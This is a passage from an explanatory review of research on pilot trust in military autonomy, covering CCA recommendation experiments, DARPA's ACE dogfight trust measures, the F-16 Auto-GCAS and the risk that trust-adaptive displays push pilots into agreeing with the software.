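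A mission lasted up to 15 minutes and included five radar tracks, each either a real target or a decoy. The CCAs combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each track. Participants were to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack, so Wingman 2's 82% would have qualified. The experimenters controlled whether the score was accurate or misleading, and participants could open each aircraft's own data to check it. After every decision, participants saw a message with the correct answer, so they learned whether they had been right.

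Each participant flew four missions. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet whenever they liked, and the control blinked after 45 seconds without a rating. They also completed a longer trust questionnaire after each mission.

Trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that Scielzo and Lin classify as having good recommendations and 2.37 in the two with bad ones (p < 0.01, partial η² = 0.46). Participants also followed more recommendations and identified more tracks correctly in the good missions. Participants therefore adjusted their trust in the right direction, but the message after each decision made that easier than it would be in combat.

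Trust scores from the questionnaire correlated with how many tracks participants identified correctly (0.41) and how often they followed recommendations (0.48). The in-flight trust ratings did not significantly predict either outcome, although the paper's discussion describes both trust measures as related to performance.

Even those correlations may reveal little about trust, because they appear to combine all four missions. Good recommendations would raise both trust and accuracy, so the two could rise together across missions even if trusting participants did no better than doubtful ones on the same mission.

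The paper also describes two of the missions inconsistently:

| Mission | Design table | Results text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, then two good | The same |
| 2 | All good | The same |
| 3 | All bad | Three good, then two bad |
| 4 | Two good, then three bad | All bad |

The analysis groups missions 2 and 3 as "good" and missions 1 and 4 as "bad". According to the results text, 8 of the 10 recommendations in the "good" missions were good, compared with 2 of 10 in the "bad" missions. The design table gives 5 of 10 and 4 of 10, which would mean that participants gave high ratings to a system that misled them five times out of five. The text is therefore more likely to be correct, but the paper does not resolve the conflict.

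This weakens the claim that first impressions fixed participants' trust for the rest of a mission. Even if the text is correct, mission 3 began well and was mostly good, while mission 1 began badly and was mostly bad, so trust could have followed the total number of good suggestions. Hartzler and colleagues found some separate evidence for first impressions, since people rejected more good suggestions in missions that began with poor ones. However, they also report that neither trust ratings nor responses differed significantly among the four missions.

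The heart-rate result is weaker still. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, and the researchers had usable data only for pilots. Heart rate within 30 seconds of a feedback message differed significantly from heart rate during the rest of the mission, but the difference was 0.02 on a logarithmic scale. Individual readings had a standard deviation of about 0.28, so the two sets overlapped almost completely. A change at that moment could also reflect surprise or the effort of reading. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley left such measures out of their analysis because the measures track arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

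Finally, the experiment varied the accuracy of the recommendations but not the explanation, so it can't show that explaining helps. A team could test that by showing the confidence score with and without reasons, at both levels of accuracy. If reasons improve calibration, pilots who see them should accept more of the accurate recommendations or fewer of the misleading ones, without getting worse at the other. Trust ratings would not be enough to tell, as the first RoboLeader experiment showed.

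### Measuring trust in a dogfight

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs the Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. In its best-known tests, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 in dogfights with a safety pilot on board (Breaking Defense, 2024). Pilots in the programme had more at stake than a drone's supervisor because they were sitting in the aircraft the software flew.

ACE's trust research studied whether a pilot could leave the dogfight to the software and manage the wider battle. Test pilots flew in a two-seat L-29 jet at the University of Iowa while sensors recorded their physical responses, according to Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations*. In the first phase, a team led by SoarTech combined these data with records of how pilots used the system (Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021)). Taylor,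 of SoarTech, lists heart rate, skin conductance and eye tracking among the signals. The behavioural signs were whether pilots took back control and how much attention they gave to other tasks.

In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) used similar measures with nine pilots in live flights. They recorded when pilots disengaged the software, how often they checked on it and how hard they were working, and compared these with ordinary trust ratings. They did not assess whether each pilot's trust was appropriate, leaving that for later work. To judge that, researchers would also need to know what the software would have done next each time a pilot took over. They could then tell whether the pilot had shown good judgement by preventing a dangerous manoeuvre or had trusted the software too little and interrupted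 a winning one.

A later experiment, partly funded by ACE, tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the software and their other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026) report in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* that the system improved task performance, raised trust and reduced workload. These results are promising, but the increase in trust is beneficial only if pilots would still catch the software's mistakes.

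### Automatic collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) already takes control without the pilot's approval. When it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force introduced it in 2014, and *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) reports that it had saved 13 pilots. Pilots nevertheless put up "fierce resistance" to it, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), and they can switch it off.

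*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots about what shaped their trust in the system. The most important factor was that the system didn't interrupt them needlessly. To achieve this, developers had pilots fly toward the ground, pull up when they reached their own limit and rate their anxiety. The system waits until after a pilot would normally have acted, but still leaves enough time to clear the ground.

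The pilots also trusted Auto-GCAS because they had seen it work reliably in tests and because its manoeuvre was the one they had learned to fly. Two chevrons on the head-up display move together as a pull-up approaches, which helped pilots anticipate what the system would do and roughly when. Pilots need no written reason for the pull-up because the system avoids only the ground. Hobbs and Li report that one pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

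Pilots could also trust the system too much. Lyons, Ho and colleagues warn that pilots could use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground than they would otherwise dare. Interviews might not reveal this, because pilots may not notice the change or may not want to admit it. An air force could instead compare flight recordings from before and after the system was introduced to see whether pilots fly closer to the ground with it.

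The method for avoiding needless interruptions could also help set Wingman 2's 70% rule. Pilots in a simulator could fly the escort's route themselves, with suspected missile sites at different confidence levels, and turn away when they thought it necessary. If most pilots held their course at 75%, they would probably regard many of Wingman 2's detours as false alarms. The comparison is limited because Auto-GCAS acts only in the last moments before a crash, when almost any pilot would want it to, while pilots may reasonably disagree about a detour.

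### Displays that adapt to the pilot's trust

A trust-adaptive display changes what it shows when the pilot seems to trust the software too much or too little. If Wingman 2's pilot accepted every detour near an airport without checking, the display could open the evidence automatically. Scielzo and Lin hope that in-flight ratings and bodily signals will eventually control such displays.

Taylor describes a prototype display for pilots to use while software flies their aircraft in a dogfight. A virtual-reality headset showed whether the software classed the aircraft as offensive, neutral or defensive, and gave the aircraft's chance of winning in the next 30 seconds, such as 75%. It also warned of upcoming hard turns. Pilots found the offensive-to-defensive label useful, though some wanted to see it only when they were on the defensive. The chance of winning was hard to calculate and would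 be useful only if it was reliable. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, so the display had to slow the changes down to a rate that people could follow.

To adapt, such a display needs a measure of the pilot's trust and an estimate of the software's reliability, and either can be wrong. As with deviation flags, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a pilot overtrusts the software in 10 of every 100 minutes. If the measure detects 8 of those minutes but also wrongly indicates overtrust in 18 others, 18 of the 26 changes to the display, more than two-thirds, will be mistakes.

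The benefit is also uncertain. In an experiment Taylor cites, Okamura and Yamada improved calibration by showing a cue only when trust seemed wrong, but similar messages did not improve accuracy in the 2025 Western Australian experiment.

### The risk of steering pilots toward agreement

A display that responds to a pilot's doubts could overcome them whether or not they are justified. Some descriptions of the research mention only increasing trust. Gibbs and colleagues write that a system should measure trust so that it can "regain operator confidence", and Breaking Defense describes ACE as seeking to increase trust. Taylor takes the risk more seriously, noting that a display must sometimes signal that the user should trust the system less.

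Even a display built to correct both overtrust and undertrust can steer a pilot wrongly. Suppose its designers estimate that Wingman 2's classifier is right 95% of the time and that pilots are right 80% of the time. When a pilot hesitates over the 82%, the display treats this as undertrust and adds a reassuring message. But the pilot is hesitating because there is an airport at that spot, and the classifier has mistaken the airport's radar for a missile site. The message weakens the pilot's doubt, which was the only protection against this error.

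Workload makes the problem worse. The 17 Army aviators were more likely to follow prompts to switch on the automation when they were busier, regardless of their trust ratings. Pilots may therefore accept a prompt more readily at a busy moment, even if it gives them no better reason to do so.

If a low rating brings more messages, a busy pilot may learn to give high ratings to avoid them, and the measure will then be worthless.

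Even a fixed display influences its user to some extent, so the objection doesn't rule out adaptation, but it does suggest limits. The display could change how prominently evidence appears but never hide evidence against a recommendation. When the pilot has doubts, it should show facts the pilot can check, such as the direction of the radar signal, rather than offer general reassurance. The pilot should be able to see when the display has adapted and turn adaptation off, and the event log should record each change for the debrief.

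A team can test whether the adaptive display steers pilots by comparing it with a fixed display that contains the same facts. The test must include some wrong recommendations in which the software is highly confident, because reassurance does the most harm in those cases. If pilots using the adaptive display accept more of both the right and the wrong recommendations, the display is making them more compliant. It improves calibration only if they get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.
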